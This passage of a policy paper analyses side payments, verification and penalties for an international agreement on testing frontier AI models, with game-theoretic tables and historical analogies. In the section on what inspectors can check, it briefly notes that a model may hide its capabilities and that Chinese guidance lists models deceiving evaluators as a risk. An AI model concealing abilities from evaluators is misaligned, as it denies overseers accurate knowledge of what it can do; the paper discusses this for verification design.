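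Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Libya's experience does not prove that a nuclear weapon would have prevented the attack, but it makes it harder to persuade a government to give up a strategic advantage in return for a promise.

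A testing agreement between the United States and China would also be between rivals, but what they gave up would be less permanent than Ukraine's surrender of its warheads. A country that stopped being paid could stop its tests the next day, though it couldn't recover the months of lead it lost while waiting for results, or the secrets evaluators had already seen. If it accepted those losses in return for a promise of future help, it would be in much the same position as Ukraine under the Budapest memorandum. Testing also has no unit as simple as the warhead, which both sides could count to see how much Ukraine had delivered and what it was owed.

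### The four cases compared

| | Fur seals | Ozone | Nuclear technology | Ukraine | Frontier AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Canada and Japan, which stopped sealing at sea | Developing countries, for the part the fund covers | Countries that gave up the option of a bomb | Ukraine | Mainly the United States and China |
| Who gained | Owners of the breeding islands | Everyone | Everyone, especially the five nuclear powers | The United States, Russia and other countries | Most countries |
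| Payment | A share of the skins, with cash advances | Agreed incremental costs | Reactors, materials and training | Reactor fuel, dismantling aid and security promises | None yet |
| Condition | No sealing at sea | Agreed cuts, with reports before each instalment | No weapons, with inspections, but some outsiders also got help | Warheads delivered in stages | Undecided |
| Result | Herd recovered; Japan left in 1941 | Ozone-depleting chemicals almost gone | Few new nuclear powers, but aid helped some programmes | Warheads gone by 1996; Russia later invaded | – |
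| Was payment the cause? | Probably necessary, alongside import bans | Probably important for China and India, alongside trade restrictions | Doubtful | It affected timing and terms | – |
| Countable output | Yes | Yes, with some gaps | Yes, for declared material | Yes | Spending and delay, but not safety |
| Cheap substitute | Yes, hunting on land | Yes, for many uses | Only an ally's protection | No | No |
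| Small cost relative to national wealth | Yes | Yes | Not for countries under threat | Not for Ukraine | Yes for tests, perhaps not for delay |
| Rivalry between payer and recipient | Some, but not over seals | Little over the chemicals | In some cases | Severe between Russia and Ukraine | Severe between the United States and China |

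## Computing power, model access and testing capacity as payment

Members of past treaties received seal skins, factory equipment and reactor fuel as well as cash, and most proposals for AI also offer goods or services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that a government may value cash more than goods of the same price, because it can spend the cash on AI or on anything else it needs.

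The governments that would have to pay have reasons to prefer payment in kind to cash. Foreign aid is hard to defend to taxpayers, and in 2023 only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent more on it than the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income. A government can also stop providing a service if the recipient breaks its promise, but it can't recover cash that the recipient has spent. Some of the most valuable goods, such as the best AI chips, are not freely for sale. The US government decides which countries may import those chips, and granting an export licence costs it almost nothing.

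Model access can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, because the training cost is fixed and each new customer adds only the cost of running the model. Suppose a year's access for one country costs 10 to run and sells for 50, but the country would pay no more than 40. Giving it access loses no sale, so the gift costs 10 and is worth 40 to the recipient. If the country would have paid the full price, however, the giver loses a sale of 50 and the recipient saves 50, which is no better than a cash payment. Governments don't own the models, so they would have to pay developers for the access or persuade them to provide it.

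### What each form costs and is worth

Advanced chips are probably the most valuable of these goods to a country that wants its own AI industry, and the riskiest to give. The recipient normally pays the market price, so the giver's main sacrifice is that its own developers get fewer chips when supplies are short. The recipient gains little unless it also has electricity, data centres and engineers. Chips are hard to take back, but Belfield argues that they are hard to stockpile, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. A giver can therefore punish a recipient by withholding the next delivery.

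Belfield also describes features that would make chips safer to export. Some chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digitally signed permit. Others would connect to one another too slowly to form the large clusters needed for frontier training. O'Keefe (2024) warns in *Chips for Peace* that it is still unclear how well such mechanisms would hold up against a well-funded adversary.

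With cloud computing, the hardware stays with the provider, which can expand, reduce or end the service, although a customer can keep any model it has already trained. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The provider gives up capacity it could have sold, and the recipient avoids a large investment in hardware.

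Access to finished models is easiest to control through an API, an interface that passes customers' requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can cut off this access at any time, but it can't take back a copy of the weights. At early 2025 prices, moderate use of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and companies already sell their models in most countries. Richer recipients would therefore value access mainly if it came earlier than for other customers or with a guarantee that nobody would cut it off.

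Model access may reduce the number of countries trying to build frontier models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing.

Help with defence could include software that finds flaws in a country's computer systems, early warnings of attacks, or systems that detect a new disease in public health data. It also protects the giver, since cyberattacks and diseases spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues compare it to the American practice of sharing satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. But the shared benefit makes this help a poor reward for signing an agreement, because the giver would endanger itself by withholding warnings from a country that refused to sign. Warnings are safer to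 share than the tools that produce them, since attackers can use those tools to find flaws.

A share of AI revenue is the benefit most like cash. Besides the windfall clause, Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to other countries. The fund's income would grow with the companies' profits, and so probably as AI disrupted more jobs. But recipients have reason to doubt promises about future profits. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to a non-profit, but later reportedly planned to drop the cap to attract investment.

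Places in a joint laboratory are expensive because the members must first build it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the cost of a leading training run would rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. Both projections assume that past growth continues, and some of the other forecasts cited in the paper are several times higher. If ten countries split the cost of the cluster equally, each would pay about $2 billion. A member that left would lose access to future models, but its scientists would take home what they had learned.

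Testing staff and tools cost far less. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, a unit of 20 people would cost $7 million a year, plus a little for computing. The recipient could then check foreign models itself. The leaders who signed the September 2026 statement requested something close to this for every region. The giver could call its own staff home, but the local people they had trained would keep their skills. Those people might leave the country, however. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were staying there in 2022.

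| Form | Cost to the giver | Worth to the recipient | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it strengthen a rival's AI programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Fewer chips for its own developers | High, if the country has electricity and engineers | Only future deliveries, unless the chips have remote controls | Yes, very directly |
| Cloud computing | Capacity it could have sold | High, with no hardware to buy | Yes, but not models already trained on it | Yes, unless the provider limits training |
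| Model access | Low, unless it replaces a sale | High if access is cheaper, earlier or guaranteed | Yes for an API, no for weights | Somewhat through an API, much more with weights |
| Help with defence | Staff time and some secrets | High for countries with weak defences | Yes, but the giver becomes less safe too | Little for warnings, more for tools |
| Share of revenue | Possibly very large, but mostly in the future | Flexible but uncertain | Yes, unless the recipient already owns shares | Only if the recipient can buy chips and talent |
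| Place in a joint laboratory | Billions of dollars, shared among members | Models, skills and a say in decisions | Future models only | Yes, if a member is or becomes a rival |
| Testing staff and tools | A few million dollars a year | Its own judgement of foreign models | Staff yes, skills no | Little, except for the most advanced tests |

### Four proposals and their conditions

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. They divide the options into sharing resources such as chips and data, access to AI systems, and money. They distinguish three motives: helping poorer countries grow, letting them develop and regulate technology in their own way, and advancing the interests of the leading states.

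A safety condition fits the last of these motives best. A donor that mainly wants to reduce poverty has little reason to exclude a poor country for not signing a testing agreement, and foreign conditions could undermine a country's ability to make its own choices. But a leading state could give access only to countries that join an agreement to reduce AI risks, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as one way to overcome free riding. They recommend starting immediately with internet infrastructure and AI applications for health care or farming, which they consider low-risk, while governments discuss more ambitious plans.

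O'Keefe's proposal makes the condition explicit. Members would make three commitments:

- to hold frontier AI systems developed or deployed in their territory to common safety standards, probably starting with tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment
- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the Global South
- to keep high-risk systems, and the hardware needed to build them, away from non-members

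Benefit sharing compensates members for the burdens of regulation. Recipients could choose from subsidised model access, help with adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit sharing could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. This threat depends on the United States and its allies continuing to control the chip supply chain. O'Keefe put their share of its value at more than 90 percent in 2024, but noted that China was trying to build its own supply chain.

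Belfield would attach the condition to chips alone. An international agency would set safeguards and check whether countries followed them, and only compliant countries could import large quantities of the most advanced chips. These are less than 1 percent of high-end chips, so ordinary computing would be unaffected. For a country that can already buy the chips freely, this is more a threat than a payment, because it would lose access if it didn't comply and gain nothing new if it did. That lowers W(out) but does not raise W(in). But export controls already limit what China can buy, so the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. Even so, Belfield thinks the agency would more likely start with American allies and without China.

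Abecassis and colleagues wrote for "AI bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. They estimated that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. In their view, a bridge power must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind by avoiding them. They proposed that these countries build frontier models together. Members would have guaranteed, cheap access to the models, possibly with licensing rights in proportion to their contributions.

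The Oxford blueprint treats responsible development as a goal and a way to attract researchers, but it doesn't make domestic testing of models a condition of membership. Founders could easily add that condition, since they would be writing the rules for a new laboratory. Members would still need chips sold mainly by American companies, so the United States would keep some influence over the project.

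None of these plans offers the United States much for slowing its own developers. O'Keefe would have the United States regulate those developers and help pay other countries. In return, it would get more control over the spread of dangerous systems, and perhaps more customers. That may satisfy a government worried about other countries' models, but not one that mainly fears losing its lead.

### American and Chinese offers in 2026

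American chip policy has long varied with how much the US government trusts each country. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration divided the world into three groups and placed almost no limits on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration revoked the rule on 16 November 2026, when it tightened restrictions on China.

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that might supply large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries. It also extends licensing requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese news site IT之家. Singapore is included even though it led some of the joint tests by national institutes and signed the September call for mandatory testing. The rule responds to the risk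 that chips or computing will reach China, and a country can't avoid it by testing models.

The same day, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies for its export programme, which promotes complete packages of American chips, data tools, models, security measures and applications. The department's *AI Consortia* lists three benefits for these groups: faster processing of export licences, priority access to federal financing, and help from American officials in winning foreign business. The companies still have to find buyers, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The State Department has a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

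The export programme's published conditions are mainly about China. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher. David Fogel, the Commerce official responsible for global markets, told Congress in July that this was "a race America has to win", as quoted in IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*. None of these accounts mentions a requirement for the buyer's government to test models.

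In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the export programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. Faster licences or cheaper loans could serve as side payments if Washington reserved them for countries that accepted a testing obligation. The export package already includes security measures, so adding test results would be a modest change for exporters.

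China made its own offer in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which named shared benefits as one of three basic principles. Dennis and colleagues report that China promised poorer countries support for AI infrastructure and access to AI products and services. O'Keefe expected Chinese technological aid to come with fewer conditions than his own scheme would. Chinese developers also publish open-weight models, and Abecassis and colleagues note that even American start-ups increasingly use them. If the United States demanded safety tests from its customers and China did not, some would probably go to China.

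The two governments could prevent this by agreeing to attach the same testing condition to their exports. Each would then lose fewer customers by insisting on it. But they would first have to recognise each other's tests, or a buyer could have a Chinese certificate that American exporters did not accept.

### A middle power considers an offer

Suppose country H hosts several frontier developers and country M hosts none. H offers M a 20-person testing unit and guaranteed access to those developers' best models. In return, M must bar companies and public bodies on its territory from using frontier models that have not passed the shared tests. H's developers already run those tests voluntarily. The numbers are in millions of dollars a year, and all are invented except the estimate of $7 million for the testing unit.

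The offered models are worth 60 to M, but M could get 40 from models already on the market, so the offer adds only 20.

| | Country M | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 20 from better models, 10 from the testing unit | 12 in sales won from developers of uncertified models, 10 in safety |
| Costs | 5 to enforce the rule, 15 from giving up uncertified models | 8 to supply the models, 7 for the testing unit |
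| Net gain | 10 | 7 |

M would refuse if its alternatives became worth more than 50. This could happen if open-weight models improved or another supplier offered good terms without conditions. Open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so an offer of the best models could lose much of its value within a year unless it included each new generation.

M might also fear that H would cut off the models in a dispute over something else, after M's tax office or hospitals had come to depend on them. If a cut-off would leave M 50 worse off than if the deal went well, M would refuse the deal when it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 20 percent a year (10 ÷ 50).

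H would refuse if M was going to buy from H's developers anyway, because without the 12 in new sales the deal would leave H 5 worse off. It would also hesitate if people in M might pass the access on to a hostile state, or if M used the certificates to keep out H's products and favour local ones.

The agreement does little to make H test more, because H's developers were already running the tests. If certification added more than 7 to their costs, H would be better off without the agreement. But a developer can use one set of test results in many countries. If ten countries like M made the same deal, H would gain 70 before any extra testing costs, and it could accept much stricter tests. This favours a common certificate over separate deals, each with its own tests.

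M's rule would also have limited effect on criminals, because it could stop a bank from buying an uncertified model but not someone at home from downloading one. Such a deal therefore does more to reward careful developers than to stop people from misusing models.

### Danger, dependence and a share of decisions

Paying a country with chips, model weights or training data can spread the danger the payment is meant to limit, because all three can help the country build dangerous models, just as some nuclear aid helped countries build weapons. Dennis and colleagues add that a payment that creates more frontier developers could increase the pressure on all of them to cut back on safety testing.

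Givers can reduce this risk by offering less dangerous goods. They could provide access through an API that limits how far users can modify a model, narrow applications for tasks such as diagnosing crop diseases, or models one or two generations old. But each restriction makes the payment less attractive. A model old enough to be safe may be no better than one the recipient can download for free, and a country that wants its own AI industry won't be satisfied with a few testing staff.

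Dependence is harder to avoid, because the power to withdraw a payment, which protects the giver, is also what worries the recipient. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could let a country grow reliant on its AI systems, then threaten to remove them unless the country changed an unrelated policy. It could also restrict trade, then offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. The five countries that need new chip licences may see the American rule as this kind of pressure, even though its stated purpose is to keep computing power from China.

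An agreement could make withdrawal less arbitrary by allowing the giver to suspend access only after an independent body found a breach of the testing rules. Recipients could also buy from several suppliers or keep an older model on their own computers as a backup. If a backup halved M's loss from a cut-off to 25, M would accept a risk of up to 40 percent a year. But a giver that thought its security was at stake might ignore the rules, so such terms would reduce dependence but not end it.

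Some governments may care more about having a say in decisions than about receiving benefits. Sharing benefits, as when a leading state pays for medical AI in a poorer country, leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. A state can change that balance by sharing power, for example by handing over the weights of a frontier model or giving other countries a vote on whether its developer may release it. The two kinds of sharing overlap, because a large enough gift of money or computing power can also make the recipient a serious competitor.

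Dennis and colleagues count a role in these decisions as another form of benefit sharing, which they call "sharing governance". They cite a UN count of participation in seven international AI governance initiatives, which found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 countries took part in none. Belfield acknowledges that critics could fault his chip agreement, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. O'Keefe would let recipients take the lead in designing the benefits, but the United States and its allies would still be the core of the agreement.

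Giving other countries a vote costs a leading state almost no money, but it may be the benefit that state is least willing to offer. The United States is unlikely to let other countries decide when OpenAI may release a model. It could more easily let members propose tests for the shared set, or give them seats on the body that investigates breaches. This might be worth more to a country like M than cheaper access, because M could make sure the tests covered its own languages and banks' software.

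China would probably want more than this if an agreement required it to stop developing the most advanced models while the United States continued. American promises of money or model access would be worth little if the United States later became powerful enough to break them without consequences. To rely on such an agreement, China would need some control over the technology before that point, which is the concession American negotiators would least want to make. China would give up much less under a testing obligation that lets both countries keep developing, so it should also need a smaller payment.

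## Checking the tests and withholding payment

A country that takes payment for testing its developers' models can keep the money and skip the tests. Suppose skipping them saves it 30, after allowing for any safety it gives up. Inspectors catch it with probability p, and if they do, it loses the payment, T, and nothing else. Cheating then costs it pT on average, so honesty pays when

pT ≥ 30

| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Smallest payment that keeps the country honest |
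|---|---|
| 10% | 300 |
| 25% | 120 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 75% | 40 |
| 100% | 30 |

Better checking can replace larger payments. An honest country collects its payment every year, so raising the chance of detection from 25 to 75 percent saves the payer 80 a year, and it could spend up to that much on inspectors. Raising the chance from 75 to 100 percent would save only another 10 a year.

A payment large enough to make a country sign may be too small to make it comply. In the earlier bargain, A lost 40 by testing, so it would sign for 40. Secretly skipping the tests would avoid that loss, so a payment of 40 makes A comply only if B is certain to catch it and withhold the payment. At 55, the price that splits the gains evenly, inspectors must catch A at least 73 percent of the time, and at 70, the most B would pay, at least 57 percent.

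### Comply, cheat or stay out

This calculation leaves out inspectors' mistakes and the option of not joining. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, includes both. The post's algebra is correct, although the discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

The player is a developer, for which membership of the scheme is worth V and following the rules costs C. A developer that cheats avoids C and gains a further G, but spends H on hiding the cheating. A sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, costs the developer F. Regulators impose it on a cheat with probability p and, by mistake, on an honest developer with probability q.

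| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Follow the rules | V − C − qF |
| Cheat secretly | V + G − H − pF |
| Stay out | 0 |

Subtracting the cheat's payoff from the honest developer's gives the margin for complying, which must be positive:

(p − q)F − (G + C − H) > 0

The honest developer must also do better than it would outside, which gives the margin for joining:

V − C − qF > 0

The first condition is the same as the earlier rule for payments if inspectors never make mistakes, the sanction is the loss of T, and G + C − H is 30.

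A heavier sanction makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes joining riskier for honest developers. In the post's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, in units such as billions of euros. Regulators punish half of all cheats and 6 percent of honest developers. The sanction must therefore be more than 1.02 to deter cheating and less than 4.67 to keep honest developers in.

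At a sanction of 1.46, both margins are 0.19. If detection falls from 50 to 25 percent, the margin for complying drops to −0.17, and the sanction has to exceed 2.37 to make it positive again. False alarms can do more damage, because once regulators wrongly punish about 19 percent of honest developers, the lower and upper limits on the sanction meet and no sanction works.

The post also models membership as becoming more valuable as the scheme grows. The value of membership, V, is 0.80 times the share of frontier AI capacity that is both inside the scheme and reliably checked. In the example, that share is 60 percent. With the sanction at 1.46, joining is worthwhile once the share passes 36 percent.

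When the player is a state, staying out is no longer worth 0, because outsiders benefit from members' tests. Suppose 0.50 of the 0.80 is safety that also reaches outsiders. Only members get the other 0.30, so an honest state does not gain by joining until the scheme covers 96 percent of frontier capacity.

No regulator can fine a state, so the penalty, F, is limited to what the other members can withhold, and a state that expects a heavy penalty can leave the agreement. The gain from a violation, G, may include a military advantage. A state's intelligence services can also help its developers hide a violation, though rival states' services will be looking for one.

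A government may also be honest while one of its companies is not. If members withhold payment for violations the government didn't know about, they punish an honest state, but if they pay anyway, they give governments a reason not to look closely at their companies.

In a race between states, the speed of detection matters as well as its likelihood. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that if rivals notice a breach quickly, the first to cheat has only about an even chance of winning. Under its formula, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the agreement is then stable as long as a state values winning less than 2.2 times as much as the existing balance of power. If a cheating state can stay hidden until it has a 90 percent chance of winning, the limit falls to 1.2 times.

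### What inspectors can check

A payer needs to know that the developer ran the test on the model it released, put enough effort into it, and reported the results truthfully. Developers could report all this themselves, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Technically, the easiest thing to check is that the released model is the same one that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's owner. The environment computes a hash of the model's code and weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters them, and the chip signs the hash with a private key. An inspector can then compare the hash from the test with the hash of the model that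 customers use, without seeing the weights.

The method is nearly ready in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for checks between states. A government has physical possession of the chips in its country and far more money than an ordinary hacker to spend on breaking their security. Developers often update their models, and every update changes the hash, so an agreement would have to specify which changes need a new test.

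Signed records could also show that a test took place and prevent a developer from changing the scores afterwards. Effort is harder to judge. AISI found that models could solve some cyber tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. A developer could run the right test with one million tokens and truthfully report that its model had failed. Signed records could reveal the small budget, but not clumsy prompts. The model may also hide what it can do. Guidance from a Chinese standards committee now lists models deceiving evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

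The best way to check effort is to have a second team repeat some of the tests. If the team retests one model in four, it has at most a 25 percent chance of catching a developer that cheats on one model. A developer that cheats on four models has about a 68 percent chance of having at least one of them retested. But repeating a test gives the second team access to the model and usually to the method.

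| What inspectors confirm | What a rival could learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | That a new model exists and may soon be on sale | Whether there are models the developer never declared |
| It tested the released model | Almost nothing, if inspectors see only a hash | Whether someone tampered with the hardware |
| It tried hard enough | How testers draw out dangerous abilities | Whether better testers would have found more |
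| It reported truthfully | What the model can do and where its safeguards fail | Whether the developer left out other tests |

Governments could limit what they reveal. Singer (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States and China should not tell each other how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Industry-level measures of AI progress are safer to share. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier companies in both countries probably already understand these measures, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries.

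None of these checks helps if inspectors don't know that a model exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that testing public products would miss large private uses, such as cyberattacks or unsafe research. It proposes sensors on AI chips, among other tools, to account for computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine a developer's internal use of its models, its security and its safety decisions as well as its products. If the sensors showed that a data centre had done more work than its owner declared, the auditors could ask what the work was.

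Combining methods raises the chance of detection. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends using technical checks alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. If audits catch half of all cheats and intelligence agencies catch half of the rest, together they catch 75 percent, and the payment needed to keep a country honest falls from 60 to 40. The gain is smaller if the same trick fools both, as hiding a data centre well might.

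### Whether the United States and China would accept inspection

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, doubts that China or the United States would accept such checks. It argues that China cannot agree to give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries "at present", and that it may take a crisis to change this.

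Some researchers reply that verification need not expose the weights. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one country run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues that cryptography can prove what happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and favours replicable tests by third parties. This shows that outside verification has some support among Chinese scholars, though not that the Chinese government would accept it.

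These replies address China's objection better than America's. A better reply to America's objection is that only an agreement with China can hold back Chinese developers too, but that will persuade American officials only if they think the danger is serious enough to justify a delay.

The politics have also changed since Chatham House published its paper in March 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the incident channel the two governments have discussed since September would cover threats to national security. But such a channel is much easier for governments to accept than inspection, because each government chooses what to disclose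 in its warnings.

On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what the two countries could verify. They first turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "We test responsibly" is too vague, but "the model on sale has the same hash as the model we tested" is either true or false. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight (such as audits), proof (such as cryptographic records) and infrastructure (such as sensors in data centres).

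The mechanisms that Shih and colleagues describe vary in maturity, and finding practical ones that both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances, and that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A testing agreement is harder to verify than a limit on computing, because a test can be poor even when the records of it are perfect.

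Neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet well placed to vouch for its own developers. American developers give CAISI access voluntarily. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express notes that Chinese rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release over the past year.

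An agreement could therefore begin with modest checks and pay more for stronger ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels to standardise what different audits can establish. It recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A fund could pay a higher rate for each successive level, to give countries a reason to accept closer inspection. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, prefers a more modest course that he calls "AI safety in parallel". If each country works separately, it doesn't have to admit the other's inspectors, but it can't be sure what the other has done.

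### Ways to make cheating expensive

Detection deters cheating only if the cheater loses something when caught. A payer can threaten that loss in several ways, and the choice affects how much the recipient has to trust the payer.

| Method | What a cheat loses | Risk to an honest recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in stages | The next instalment | The payer stops after a stage is complete |
| Money held by a third party | The money held, and any deposit of its own | The third party makes a mistake or takes sides |
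| Revocable access | Models or computing it has come to rely on | The giver cuts it off over another dispute |
| Trade restrictions | Sales and supplies | Members use safety as an excuse for protectionism |

Suppose a country agrees to test three models at a cost of 10 each and receives 20 after each verified test. If the payer doesn't pay after the first test, the country loses 10, rather than the 30 it would lose if payment were due only after all three tests. The payer also doesn't have to pay 60 in advance for tests that might not happen.

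Paying in stages also lets the payer threaten to withhold more than one year's money. Suppose a country caught cheating loses this year's payment and is excluded for the next four years, during which it neither tests nor gets paid. If the yearly payment is 48, the country loses 48 now and a profit of 18 in each of the next four years, or 120 in total. If inspectors have a 25 percent chance of catching it, 48 a year is then enough to keep it honest, whereas without the exclusion it would take 120 a year. But the payer would also go without the tests for four years, so it may be tempted to let the country back in early.

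A third party, such as an international bank, could hold the money and release it once independent inspectors had confirmed the tests. The recipient could also add a deposit. If inspectors had a 25 percent chance of detecting cheating, a payment of 40 and a deposit of 80 would put 120 at stake. The payer would still spend only 40, because an honest country gets its deposit back.

Deposits work badly when inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 6 percent of honest countries, the total at stake must rise to 158 to deter cheating. An honest country would then lose 9.5 on average to false accusations, almost all of the 10 it earns by accepting 40 for tests that cost 30.

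The rules for releasing the money matter just as much. A fund that needed American and Chinese consent for every payment could get stuck, because either country could withhold consent until it got what it wanted. *International Security Applications* describes a similar problem with AI chips that need several countries' approval to keep running. If too many countries have to agree, a small group can block the system to get what it wants. With only three countries and a majority rule, two can act together against the third.

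Access to models and cloud computing is easier to withdraw than chips already delivered. How well the threat of withdrawal deters cheating depends on what the access is worth to the recipient, not what it costs the giver. Access worth 40 to the recipient deters cheating only if inspectors catch at least 75 percent of cheats. If free models improve until the access is worth 30, inspectors must catch every cheat.

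For the same reason, there is a limit to what the United States can achieve by offering or withholding chips. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Both views can be partly right, because a shortage of chips can hurt China without hurting it enough to make it accept inspections.

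### Penalties for countries that stay out

Members can also penalise countries that never join, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) simulates an agreement in which members charge at least a set price for each ton of carbon dioxide and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The model divides the world into 15 countries and regions.

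| Required carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| Any price, no tariff | Nobody joins |
| $25 | A 3% tariff achieves all the possible gains from cooperation |
| $50 | A 5% tariff achieves nearly all of them |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff |

In one example the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, because it would avoid a $15.6 billion loss in trade and gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside.

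Small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, so members' threat to impose them is easier to believe than a threat to stop their own tests.

Demanding too much of members can reduce what a club achieves. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because most regions preferred facing the tariff to bearing the cost of joining, and only a few members were left to impose it. Similarly, a testing club that required six-month delays might lead to less testing than one that required six-week delays.

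Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is hard to believe of the United States or China. He proposed changing trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but only because he considered climate change an especially grave threat. He warned against using the method for every worthy cause.

He also left out side payments because they can make a coalition unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer. A club that also paid members to test would have a similar problem unless it fixed the payments by a formula that a majority could not easily change.

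In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed a narrower penalty for AI. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would set standards and certify countries, rather than companies, for following them. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The EU already closes its market to developers that refuse its rules, whereas this plan would give governments a reason to regulate developers.

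A penalty limited to AI products is easier to justify than a tariff on all goods, but it is probably weaker. Nordhaus found the same difference in climate policy. Taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them did little to persuade countries to join a climate agreement, because much pollution comes from things countries don't export. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. A country whose developers mostly serve customers at home, or give their models away, would likewise lose little from a ban on its AI exports.

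Certification could be more persuasive for countries that buy AI. If the United States and China both joined, a country without a certificate would struggle to get any frontier models. Scholefield and colleagues think this could be a powerful incentive for other countries to sign. But this incentive could not bring in the United States and China, since it depends on both already being members.

### When the payer is tempted to cheat

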